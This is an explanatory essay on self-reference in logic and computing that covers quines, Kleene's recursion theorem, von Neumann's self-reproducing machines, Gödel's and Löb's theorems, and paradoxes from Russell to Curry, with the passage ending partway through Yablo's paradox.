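# Why human intuition fails about self-referential systems, and how to guard against it

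## How a sentence or a program can refer to itself

A sentence, program or agent is self-referential when it is about, or acts on, itself or a description of itself. An everyday example is "This sentence has five words." In technical work, logicians construct arithmetical sentences about their own provability, programmers run compilers on the compilers' own source code, and decision theorists study agents who must predict agents who are predicting them. The subject comes from logic and computer science, where Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene made it a precise tool in the 1930s. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, also study it because they reason about agents that reason about themselves.

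People who are confident about self-reference are often wrong, and one common early mistake is about whether a complete self-description is possible.

### The regress

In *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a 2020 lecture at MIT, Michael Sipser presents and then refutes an argument that no program can contain a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end, and nothing finite can do this. A program that prints "Hello, world" can keep those words in a table and print the table. It cannot keep its own whole text in a table, because the program is always bigger than the table, and trying to do so leads to "the program inside itself, inside itself, inside itself, forever".

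No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. But a program doesn't need to store a copy of its own text to obtain it, because it can compute the text from something shorter.

### A program that prints itself

A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* adds the rule that the program may not open its own source file or use any built-in facility for inspecting itself.

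The obvious way to write a program that prints its own text fails, as expected from the regress argument. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. To print `print('hello')`, a programmer has to wrap that whole text in another `print` and another pair of quotation marks. A program of this form is always at least nine characters longer than the text it prints, so it can never print itself.

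What closes it is using one string twice. In Python the mark `%r` inside a string stands for a gap, and the expression `s % t` fills the gap in `s` with the string `t`, complete with quotation marks. Nothing prevents `t` from being `s`:

```python
s = 'A text and its quotation: %r'
print(s % s)
```

This prints `A text and its quotation: 'A text and its quotation: %r'`. The string has gone in once as the frame and once as the filling. It remains only to choose a frame that matches the program's own text, with the gap at the spot where the quoted string stands. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, gives the result:

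```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Here `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. On the second line, Python replaces `%r` in the string with the string itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output consists of `s = ` from the frame, the quoted string from the filling, and then the line break and `print(s % s)` from the frame, which together make up the whole program.

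Python executes the second line and only copies the string. Sipser calls these two parts the action and the template. The action would work on any string with one gap in it. The regress argument goes wrong by assuming that the string must contain the whole program. The string is 20 characters long and the program 40, not counting the final line break. The string contains everything in the program except itself, with a two-character mark in the gap, and the second line is enough to rebuild the rest.

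The trick works in English as well as in Python. Sipser's English version is the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. A reader who follows it writes out exactly what was on the page. "Write this sentence" would achieve the same thing in fewer words, but it relies on the word "this", and the aim is to achieve self-reference without such a word.

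People who avoid the first trap can still fall into a second, which is trying to store each part of a self-printing program inside the other. Sipser also builds a self-printing Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer, with a finite set of rules and a paper tape, that theorists use as their standard model of computation. Part A of Sipser's machine stores the text of part B and prints it on the tape. B must then supply the text of A, which it does by reading the tape and computing the machine that prints what is written there. B can't store A's text the way A stores B's, because each part would then have to be longer than the other. Sipser's students asked whether this was still circular. It isn't, because a programmer can write B first without knowing anything about A, and then use B's finished text to write A.

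### Kleene's recursion theorem

Programs can do more useful things with their own source code than print it. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer write any program as if it had access to its own source code. More precisely, for every program M that takes a program text and another input x, there is a program Q that, given only x, does whatever M does when given Q's text and x.

The University of Waterloo's proof runs three programs in a row.

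- P writes one fixed text on the tape, in front of the input x.
- R takes whatever program text N it finds there and replaces it with the text of the program "print N, then run N".
- M is the program the programmer wanted in the first place.

R does not depend on M, so the programmer can write R once and use it with any M. Let ⟨RM⟩ be the text of R followed by M, let P be the program that prints ⟨RM⟩, and let Q be P followed by R and then M. When Q runs on x, P leaves ⟨RM⟩ and x on the tape. R then turns ⟨RM⟩ into the text of the program "print ⟨RM⟩, then run RM", which is Q. So when M starts, Q's text and x are on the tape. If M does nothing, Q is a quine.

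Kleene himself took much less space. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the theorem appears "unbilled", with its proof, in the last two lines of a section of a short note of 1938. Number all programs, and write {e}(x) for the result of running program number e on input x. Let S(e, n) be the number of the program obtained from program e by fixing its first input at n. Given any computable f, let e₀ be the number of a program that computes f(S(t, t), x) from t and x, and set z = S(e₀, e₀). Then, as Moschovakis lays it out on a slide,

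{z}(x) = {S(e₀, e₀)}(x) = {e₀}(e₀, x) = f(S(e₀, e₀), x) = f(z, x).

Program z does what f does when f's first input is z's own number. The expression S(e₀, e₀) plugs a program's own number into that program, just as `s % s` plugs a string into itself.

The theorem gives short proofs of some hard results. Suppose a program T could decide, for every program and every input, whether the program accepts the input. We could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs T on that text and the current input, and does the opposite of T's output. T would be wrong about this program whatever it output, so no such T exists. The theorem also shows that, for any computable procedure that turns programs into programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. This program obtains its own text, applies the procedure to it and runs the result. It is called a fixed point of the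 procedure because the transformation leaves its behaviour unchanged, though not necessarily its text. So, contrary to what most people would guess, no mechanical rewriting scheme can change the behaviour of every program.

### Machines that build machines

The regress argument has a physical version, which people reportedly believed. A car factory must contain both the plans for a car and the robots that carry them out, so it seems that the factory must be more complicated than the car. By the same reasoning, a factory that made copies of itself would have to be more complicated than itself.

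John von Neumann described this expectation in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He said people are "always tempted to assume" that an automaton that builds another must be the more complicated of the two, because it needs both a full description of its product and the means to act on that description. Complexity should therefore fall with each generation. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966), which Arthur Burks assembled from von Neumann's later lectures and an unfinished manuscript, adds that the opposite belief is equally obvious, and a person can come to hold either one within a minute. Anyone who looks at living things sees them reproduce without losing complexity and, over evolutionary time, grow more elaborate.

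The manuscript makes the pessimistic belief precise. In its model, space is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a machine fits into a rectangle of α by β cells. A plan of the machine has to list one number for each cell and six more for position and size, with punctuation between them, which takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells. The machine has at most αβ cells, so its plan is more than twice as big as it is and cannot fit inside.

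Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine uses three devices. Automaton A builds whatever machine an instruction describes. Automaton B copies instructions without regard to their content. A controller C has A follow an instruction, has B copy it, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases that machine. Let D be the three devices together, and let I be an instruction that describes D. When I is inserted into D, A follows I and builds a new D, B copies I, and C puts the copy into the new D. The offspring is therefore identical to its parent, including the instruction I.

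The instruction I describes only D. Nothing describes the instruction itself, and nothing needs to, because B copies it. As in the quine, the instruction is used once as orders to follow and once as material to copy, and A plays the role of the action. Von Neumann noted that this isn't a vicious circle, because D is complete before anyone writes I. He also explained why B should copy the instruction and not the machine. Copying something requires probing it cell by cell. Probing a working machine is likely to activate parts of it and change it, while the instruction stays the same when probed.

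The scheme will also carry a passenger. If the instruction describes D together with some further device F, the machine reproduces itself and builds an F each time, and the next generation inherits the instruction to do likewise. (Compilers that pass a hidden change on to their successors exploit the same opening.)

The construction refutes the claim that complexity must always fall, but von Neumann thought the intuition was partly right. He conjectured that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, really would make only simpler machines. The detailed design was less secure than the argument. Burks had to finish it himself, and he found errors in the manuscript ranging from slips to faults that required considerable redesign, though all of them could be fixed. Nobody ran such a machine until 1994, when Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili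 did so with an extended version of von Neumann's rules, as Pesavento reports in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

### Proofs as numbers

A sentence of arithmetic doesn't run or print anything, so it is less clear how the trick could work there. The explanation requires some technical terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* is a reliable source for them.

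A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A proof in the system is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is therefore always mechanical, though finding one may not be.

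The standard formal system for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for "the next number", addition and multiplication, and an axiom of induction for each formula. By this axiom, if the formula holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a number, then it holds for every number. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

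A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency is the minimum requirement, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences. A system is complete if it proves either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of its language.

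Gödel's first step was to translate statements about formulas into statements about numbers. He assigned a number to each symbol and used a little number theory to pack any sequence of numbers into a single one. Every formula and every proof then has a code number, much as a computer stores every document as a string of zeros and ones. The code of a formula φ is written ⌜φ⌝. Checking whether a number p codes a proof of the formula with code n is a calculation, and PA can prove the correct answer for any given p and n.

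There is an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of φ. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because the proof has a definite number and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. If φ has no proof, PA can prove of each individual number that it does not code one, but may be unable to prove the general statement that no number does.

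### "I am not provable"

The quine trick for sentences goes by the name of the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one gap x, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In words, PA proves that D holds if and only if D's own code number has the property A. Such a D is called a fixed point of A.

The regress stands in the way here exactly as it did for programs. The direct method would be to find a number n that is the code of the sentence A(n), and in the usual coding schemes there is no such number. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gets by without one. Let B(x) be the formula:

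*if one takes the formula with code x and puts the number x in its gap, the code of the resulting sentence has property A.*

Substitution is a mechanical operation on codes, so arithmetic can express this. The formula B(x) has a code of its own, k. Let D be B(k), the sentence formed by putting k in the gap of B(x). D is the claim that putting k in the gap of the formula with code k gives a sentence whose code has property A. That formula is B(x), so the resulting sentence is D itself. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to the claim that D's code has property A. B(x) serves as the template and k as the quoted template, so D describes how to compute its own code without containing it.

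Gödel (1931), in *On formally undecidable propositions of Principia Mathematica and related systems I*, used such a sentence to establish what is now the first incompleteness theorem. Let A(x) be "no number codes a proof of the formula with code x". The lemma yields a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proves G. Then PA also proves □G, because the proof of G can be checked within PA. But PA also proves ¬□G from G and the equivalence, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

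Suppose instead that PA proves ¬G. By the equivalence, PA then proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. But if PA is consistent, G has no proof, and PA can verify for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not code one. Proving that such a number exists while ruling out each number individually need not produce an outright contradiction, so consistency alone does not exclude this case. Gödel needed a somewhat stronger assumption, which soundness guarantees. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a cleverer sentence for which consistency suffices. In its modern form, the theorem is that every consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

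G is also true if PA is consistent, since G holds exactly when PA cannot prove it. Adding ¬G to PA as an axiom then gives a system that is consistent, because PA cannot prove G, but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

The slides for Sipser's lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11*, use the recursion theorem to construct a true sentence that has no proof. This version may be easier to follow than one that uses codes. Let R be a program that obtains its own text, writes the sentence "R does not accept the input 0", and searches all possible proofs for a proof of that sentence, accepting if it finds one. If the sentence had a proof, R would find it and accept, so the sentence would be false. A sound system has no proofs of false sentences, so this sentence has no proof. R therefore searches forever without accepting, which makes the sentence true.

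The lemma shows only that G is provably equivalent to a statement about G's code. Logicians often paraphrase G as "I am not provable", which is easy to remember, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that the two equivalent sentences have the same meaning. Provability in the theorem always means provability in a particular system, so the popular claim that Gödel found truths nobody can prove goes beyond the theorem. Any sentence that one system fails to prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom.

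### What counts as an intuition failure

An intuition failure here means a confident prediction that someone recorded or many people shared, and that a proof or an experiment later contradicted. Sipser's warning to students that writing a quine can easily take a couple of hours doesn't qualify, because finding a task hard is different from predicting that it is impossible. The belief that no program can print itself does qualify, and a forty-character Python program refutes it. The belief that machines can make only simpler machines also qualifies, though the evidence is thinner, because von Neumann said people were generally tempted to believe it but named nobody who did.

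The definition also excludes judgements that are merely contested. The philosopher Graham Priest, in *Inference* (2021), holds that to prove something is to establish it, so a good system of arithmetic should prove every sentence of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves φ. Priest takes this as a reason to look at systems with a different logic, including some without the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". The standard view, which he rejects, keeps the rule and gives up the demand that arithmetic prove all those sentences. No theorem has settled this disagreement about which logic to adopt, so neither side counts as refuted. But someone who predicted that PA itself would prove all those sentences would count as refuted, since by Löb's theorem only an inconsistent PA could do so.

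## Sentences that assert their own truth or provability

The German logician Gottlob Frege's confidence in his own logical laws is one of the best-documented failures of intuition in logic. Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from purely logical laws, and published the first volume of his system, *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, in 1893. In the foreword he wrote that he would accept a plainly false conclusion derived from these laws as a refutation, but that nobody would be able to derive one. Nine years later, Bertrand Russell derived one in a three-line argument.

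Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Per Martin-Löf each published a formal system that, like Frege's, turned out to prove a contradiction. Each time, the contradiction came from a rule that looked harmless.

### Four rules that looked harmless

Frege's Basic Law V states that two concepts have the same class exactly when the same things fall under both. Frege also let any formula define a concept. Together, these guarantee that for any condition one can state, there is a class of exactly the things that meet it. For example, the condition "x is a horse" gives the class of horses, which seems harmless. Frege said Basic Law V was the only one of his laws he could imagine anyone disputing, but he kept it.

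Some classes are members of themselves and some are not. The class of horses is not a horse, so it is not a member of itself. The class of all things that are not horses is also not a horse, so it is a member of itself. Russell took the condition "x is not a member of x". By Frege's rule there is a class R of exactly the things that meet it, so for every x,

x ∈ R ↔ x ∉ x.

This holds for every x whatever, so it holds for R:

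R ∈ R ↔ R ∉ R.

1. Suppose R ∈ R. Then, by the equivalence, R ∉ R, which contradicts the supposition. So R ∉ R.
2. Since R ∉ R, the equivalence gives R ∈ R.
3. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other.

Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume was already at the printer's. Frege added an afterword with a repaired law, but later logicians derived a contradiction from it too, assuming only that there are at least two objects.

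Thirty years later, Church tried building logic on functions instead of classes. In his 1932 system, any expression containing a variable defines a function, and a function can take anything as its argument, including itself. He hoped to keep out Russell's paradox by restricting the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. But the three lines above don't depend on that law. They require only that a supposition that leads to a contradiction be false, not that R be either in or out of itself.

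Two of Church's students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, proved in 1935 that every sentence of his system was provable. Rosser describes this in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus* (1984), under the heading "A Debacle". The proof also showed that a similar system by Haskell Curry was inconsistent. Church is a less clear case of misplaced confidence than Frege, because Church had written in 1933 that his system might be inconsistent, as Kleene points out in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981).

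Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) had more elaborate defences. Quine separated the classes that can be members of other classes, which he called elements, from those that can't. A class was an element if the variables in its defining formula could be numbered so that, wherever "x ∈ y" occurred, y's number was exactly one higher than x's. The formula "x ∉ x" can't be numbered this way, so Russell's R is not an element and causes no trouble. But a phrase like "for every class" inside such a formula could range over all classes, including the non-elements. In 1942 Rosser showed that this harmless-looking feature brought back a paradox published by Cesare Burali-Forti in 1897. Hao Wang repaired the system by letting these phrases range over elements only, and Quine adopted the repair in the 1951 edition.

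Burali-Forti's paradox is about orderings with no endless descending sequence. Arranging all such orderings by length seems to produce another ordering of the same kind that is longer than all of them, including itself.

The same idea misled the Swedish logician Martin-Löf around 1971. *An intuitionistic theory of types* describes a theory in which every mathematical object has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers". Types seem to be objects too, so the first version had an axiom that there is a type of all types, which is itself an object of that type. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Martin-Löf's version of the derivation goes as follows.

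1. Call an ordering well-founded if it has no endless descending chain. No element of a well-founded ordering lies below itself, since repeating that element forever would give an endless descending chain.
2. Because there is a type of all types, there is a type U of all well-founded orderings.
3. For two such orderings A and B, put A below B if there is an order-preserving map from A into B and some element of B lies above everything the map reaches.
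4. This relation makes U a well-founded ordering. Suppose there were an endless chain A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each below the one before. Each has an element that lies above the copy of the next. Mapping all these elements back into A₀ gives an endless descending chain in A₀, which has none.
5. So U, with this relation, is itself one of the orderings in U.
6. Every well-founded ordering A lies below U. To see this, send each element a of A to the part of A that lies below a. All these parts are elements of U, and A is an element of U that lies above every one of them.
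7. U is a well-founded ordering, so by line 6 it lies below itself, which line 1 rules out.

Martin-Löf dropped the axiom, at the price of a much weaker theory.

Frege and Martin-Löf had both given explicit arguments for trusting their systems. Frege had argued at length that every expression of his system stands for something. Martin-Löf had written out a proof that every calculation in the first version of his theory comes to an end, which would imply that the theory was consistent. The proof didn't rule out a contradiction, because its own background reasoning assumed a type of all types.

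### Curry's paradox

Kleene and Rosser's proof against Church's system was long. In 1942 Curry found a much shorter one, and it also explains why tinkering with excluded middle was hopeless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) gives the everyday form. Let C be the sentence

*If C is true, then X,*

where X can be any claim at all, such as "all numbers are prime".

1. Suppose C is true.
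2. Then things are as C states, so if C is true, then X.
3. From lines 1 and 2, X.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive X from the supposition that C is true. So, without any supposition: if C is true, then X.
5. Line 4 is the sentence C. So C is true.
6. From lines 4 and 5, X.

The same argument works for any X, so it would prove that all numbers are prime. Apart from ordinary reasoning with "if", it uses only two principles about truth. The step from line 1 to line 2 goes from "C is true" to C, and the step from line 4 to line 5 goes from C to "C is true". Logicians call the combination, "C is true if and only if C", the T-schema.

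In Church's system the paradox doesn't even need the word "true". Rosser builds the sentence out of functions. Let F be the function that turns x into "x implies A", for whatever A one wants to prove. Let φ be the function that takes x, applies x to itself, and applies F to the result. Now apply φ to itself and call the outcome Φ. By the definition of φ, Φ is F(Φ), so Φ is the same as "Φ implies A". It is the quine trick again, with φ as the template and φ also as the filling. The rest is quick:

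- Φ implies Φ.
- Replacing the second Φ by its equal, Φ implies (Φ implies A).
- So Φ implies A, because assuming the same thing twice is no different from assuming it once.
- But "Φ implies A" is Φ, so Φ holds, and therefore A.

This argument never uses "not", so, as the philosopher Peter Geach remarked in 1955, a "queer sort of negation" would not be enough to save the naive views of truth and classes. Arthur Prior added that Russell's paradox depends on only two features of "not", and that "implies X" has both. First, P and not-P together yield X, just as P and "P implies X" do. Second, if P leads to not-P, then not-P holds, and likewise if P leads to "P implies X", then P implies X. Changing the rules for negation while leaving implication alone therefore solves only part of the problem.

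Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, which adds a third truth value between true and false, can handle Russell's paradox and the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". But Moh Shaw-Kwei showed in 1954 that Curry's argument still works in this logic with the slightly longer sentence "If this sentence is true, then if this sentence is true, then X".

Logicians who want to keep the T-schema in full must reject one of the six lines. Some reject line 3 because it uses the supposition in line 1 twice, once to derive line 2 and again to combine with line 2. Others reject the move to line 4 or the final step. The more conventional response is to keep the logic and restrict the T-schema.

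Even the people who knew this paradox best later made similar mistakes. According to Rosser, the "natural" axioms for Curry's later theory of functions and their types led to another contradiction, which Curry found in 1955. Cogan's attempt that year to base mathematics on Curry's approach was also inconsistent. F. B. Fitch and Wilhelm Ackermann found provably consistent systems, Fitch mainly by weakening the rules for functions and Ackermann by severely weakening implication, but Rosser judged both systems too weak to support mathematics.

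### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable. In June 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about its opposite. Take a standard formal system, say PA, and a sentence H for which PA proves

H ↔ □H.

Is H provable, or is it independent, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes it?

Gödel's argument doesn't settle whether PA proves H. If PA proves H, then □H is true, so H is true. If PA doesn't prove H, then □H is false, so H is false. Neither case leads to a contradiction. The everyday counterpart is "This sentence is true." Calling it true or calling it false leads to no contradiction either, and nothing seems able to settle which it is.

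There was a second reason to expect no definite answer. Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that the question doesn't specify which system to use, how to number its formulas, which formula should stand for provability or how to construct the self-reference. Different choices produce different sentences, and there was no obvious reason to expect them all to have the same status. With truth in place of provability, they don't. PA can define truth for certain simple classes of sentences, and one can construct a sentence in such a class that is equivalent to the statement that it is true. Whether PA proves or refutes that sentence depends on the details of the construction.

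Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is provable in PA, as is every other sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. Since PA is sound, these sentences are all true. Anyone who reasoned by analogy with "This sentence is true" would have guessed wrong about H, but Henkin recorded no guess, so this is not a clear example of an intuition failure.

Martin Löb, then at Leeds, at first proved only that Henkin's sentence H, which asserts its own provability, is provable. The journal's referee suggested the more general result now called Löb's theorem: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The answer to Henkin's question follows immediately, because □H → H is one half of the equivalence that defines H. The referee also noticed that the method gives a paradox in ordinary language, the form of Curry's paradox given above, which Löb printed at the end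 of the paper. Many years later, Henkin confirmed to Albert Visser that he had been the referee.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof needs three facts about □.

- **Fact 1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **Fact 2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
- **Fact 3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is Fact 1 again, as a theorem of PA.

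Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), from line 1 by Facts 1 and 2.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), from line 2 by Fact 2.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by Fact 3.
5. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, which is the assumption of the theorem.
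7. □Ψ → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. Ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □Ψ, from line 8 by Fact 1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Ψ is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true", and the two arguments run in parallel for most of the way.

| | Curry's argument | Löb's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | C ↔ (True(C) → X) | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ) |
| Suppose | True(C) | □Ψ |
| Unpack it | True(C) → X, because what is true holds | only □(□Ψ → φ) |
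| Supply the condition | True(C), the supposition again | □□Ψ, by Fact 3 |
| Combine | X | only □φ |
| Get from □φ to φ | nothing to do | possible only if PA proves □φ → φ |
| Drop the supposition | True(C) → X | □Ψ → φ |
| This is the sentence | C | Ψ |
| So it is true, or provable | True(C) | □Ψ, by Fact 1 |
| Conclusion | X | φ |

Curry's and Löb's arguments diverge at the step "Unpack it". Curry's argument goes directly from the supposition that C is true to C. Löb's argument supposes □Ψ, but Ψ does not follow directly in PA, because □Ψ means only that some number codes a proof of Ψ, and PA does not prove in general that provable sentences are true. Löb's argument therefore has to continue inside the □, and it reaches □φ where Curry's reaches X. Going from □φ to φ requires □φ → φ, which the theorem has to assume. If PA proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ, and Curry's paradox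 would be a real contradiction in arithmetic.

There is a smaller difference near the end. The argument about truth can use the principle "if C, then C is true", but PA does not in general prove the corresponding Ψ → □Ψ. For provability, we have only the rule that once PA has proved Ψ, it can prove □Ψ. That rule is enough here because line 8 has been proved without relying on any supposition.

### A system that proves its own consistency

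Now let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. An implication whose second half is false is equivalent to the negation of its first half, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the arithmetical sentence that expresses PA's consistency. If PA proved this sentence, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel announced it in 1931, long before Löb's work, and reached it differently, by carrying out the proof of the first theorem inside the system. He also came close to Löb's result. In a 1933 note he observed that no system containing arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, since the case where φ is a falsehood would give a proof of consistency. He didn't see, or at least didn't write down, that the system proves this statement only when it already proves φ.

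The theorem also accounts for why Henkin asked only whether H was provable or independent, not whether PA could refute it. Halbach and Visser suspect he had already ruled out refutation. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, the claim that PA does not prove H. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent.

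Kleene recalls that in the autumn of 1931 John von Neumann lectured at the Princeton mathematics colloquium on Gödel's results instead of his own work. Church immediately thought that his system might differ enough from Gödel's for the second theorem not to apply to it. Kleene writes that Church was right, because Church's system is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including its own consistency.

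### Which formula expresses provability?

Two years before Löb's paper, Georg Kreisel had answered Henkin differently, saying that it depends. Kreisel needed a criterion for when a formula P(x) expresses provability, and chose one that looks obvious. P(x) qualifies if, for every number n, the system proves P(n) exactly when it proves the formula with code n.

Under this criterion, a Henkin sentence can be of either kind. Henkin suggested the simplest examples, which Kreisel put in footnotes. Let Prov(x) be an ordinary formula for "the formula with code x is provable".

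For a provable Henkin sentence, use the formula "x is the code of this very sentence, or Prov(x)". More carefully, the diagonal trick supplies a term t that denotes the code of the sentence

t = t or Prov(t),

and the new formula P₁(x) is "x = t or Prov(x)". The sentence P₁(t) then ascribes P₁ to its own code. It is also trivially provable, because t = t.

For a refutable one, choose a term s that denotes the code of

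s ≠ s and Prov(s),

and let P₂(x) be "x ≠ s and Prov(x)". P₂(s) ascribes P₂ to its own code, and the system refutes it, because s ≠ s is false.

Both formulas pass Kreisel's test. P₂ agrees with Prov about every sentence except P₂(s). The system refutes P₂(s), so that sentence has no proof, and, as the test requires, the system does not prove that P₂ holds of the sentence's code. P₂ therefore picks out exactly the provable sentences, even though its Henkin sentence is refutable.

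In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that P₁ expresses "x is provable or is equal to q", for a particular number q, which is a different proposition from "x is provable" even if both are true of exactly the same numbers. He asked what happens with the standard formula, which directly expresses that some number codes a proof, and Löb answered this question.

Löb avoided having to settle what a formula really expresses. His proof works for any formula that satisfies the three facts, and the standard provability formula does. Kreisel's P₂ violates Fact 2. Some formulas that nobody would read as "provable", such as x = x, also satisfy all three, but this doesn't matter because Löb only needed the proof to cover every reasonable candidate.

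The answer depends on how one constructs the self-reference as well as on the choice of formula, as Halbach (2021) points out for P₂ in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*. Kreisel's method gives a refutable sentence. Gödel's standard diagonal construction, applied to the same P₂, gives a different sentence, with a code r that is not s. For that code the clause "r ≠ s" is true and can be dropped, leaving an ordinary Henkin sentence for Prov, which is provable by Löb's theorem. Both sentences ascribe P₂ to themselves, yet the system proves one and refutes the other. Albert Visser has also constructed a formula that passes Kreisel's test and for which even the standard construction gives a refutable sentence.

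A question about "the sentence that asserts its own provability" therefore has a definite answer only after somebody has fixed these details or proved, as Löb did, that they make no difference. Provability is unusual in that all the Henkin sentences of a formula satisfying the three facts are provably equivalent. Halbach doubts that other properties behave this way, and gives the extreme example of a sentence stating that its own code number is even.

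### Would it help to ban self-reference?

In the 1900s, Russell and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that nobody should define a thing by referring to a collection that contains it. Russell called this ban the vicious circle principle.

Taken literally, the ban rules out too much. *The tallest person in the room* identifies someone by referring to a group that includes them, and nobody objects to that. Some important mathematical definitions do the same. One way to define the natural numbers is to call a number inductive if it has every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. "Inductive" is itself a property of numbers, so the definition refers to a collection that contains the thing defined. *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (2017) recounts that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that the objection to such definitions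 would make it impossible to establish even that three is inductive, because one would have to check whether three has each of these properties, including being inductive.

Carnap's answer was that nobody proves a general statement by checking each case. If 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then 1 has it, so 2 has it, and so 3 has it. This proves that 3 has every such property, without examining the property "inductive" separately.

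Girard, who showed that Martin-Löf's theory was inconsistent, also showed that a system can contain some circularity and remain consistent. In System F, a typed programming language that Girard designed, a single program can work for all types. For example, the program that returns its input unchanged works for all types and can be applied to itself. Its type begins with "for all types", which includes the type being defined. Girard nonetheless proved that every program in System F finishes with a unique result, and consistency follows from this. Unlike Martin-Löf's theory, System F does not treat the collection of all types as a type.

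In 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church separated out the part of his original system that deals only with functions and proved it consistent. This part became the lambda calculus. Functions in it can still take themselves as arguments, and every function F still has a fixed point Φ = F(Φ). Curry and Robert Feys called the device that produces these fixed points the "paradoxical combinator", and designers of programming languages later found it useful. Church's original system was inconsistent because it combined fixed points with unrestricted rules for "implies".

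Self-reference could hardly be banned from arithmetic without losing a good deal of arithmetic too, because it requires only numbers and a mechanical operation of substitution. It is also often harmless. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in the 1970s that if a sentence refers to itself only inside □, it is provably equivalent to some sentence without self-reference. For example, Henkin's H is equivalent to 0 = 0, Gödel's G to the statement that PA is consistent, and Löb's Ψ to □φ → φ.

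Alfred Tarski's remedy, from the 1930s, arranges languages in levels rather than banning self-reference. The lowest level has no word for truth. The next has a word "true₀" that applies to sentences of the lowest level, the one above has "true₁", which applies to sentences of the two levels below it, and so on. As Priest explains in Inference, every level except the lowest has its own T-schema, which holds only for sentences from lower levels.

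Tarski restricted the T-schema but still allowed self-reference. The diagonal lemma still works at every level that includes arithmetic. For example, it gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "D is not true₀". Because D contains the word "true₀", it belongs to the second level, and "true₀" applies only to sentences of the first. D is therefore not true₀, which is what it states, so no contradiction follows.

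When truth is divided into levels, no single word covers every use of the English "true". If two witnesses each testify that most of what the other says about the case is untrue, each would need a word for truth from a higher level than the other's. Saul Kripke raised this kind of objection in 1975, and Priest reports that many logicians have since become more willing to keep the T-schema and change the logic.

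A ban on self-reference might also rule out too little. In 1993 Stephen Yablo published a paradox that seems to involve no self-reference. It consists of an infinite sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each of which is the claim that all later sentences are untrue.

1. Suppose some sentence Sₙ is true. Then all later sentences are untrue.
2. In particular, Sₙ₊₁ is untrue.
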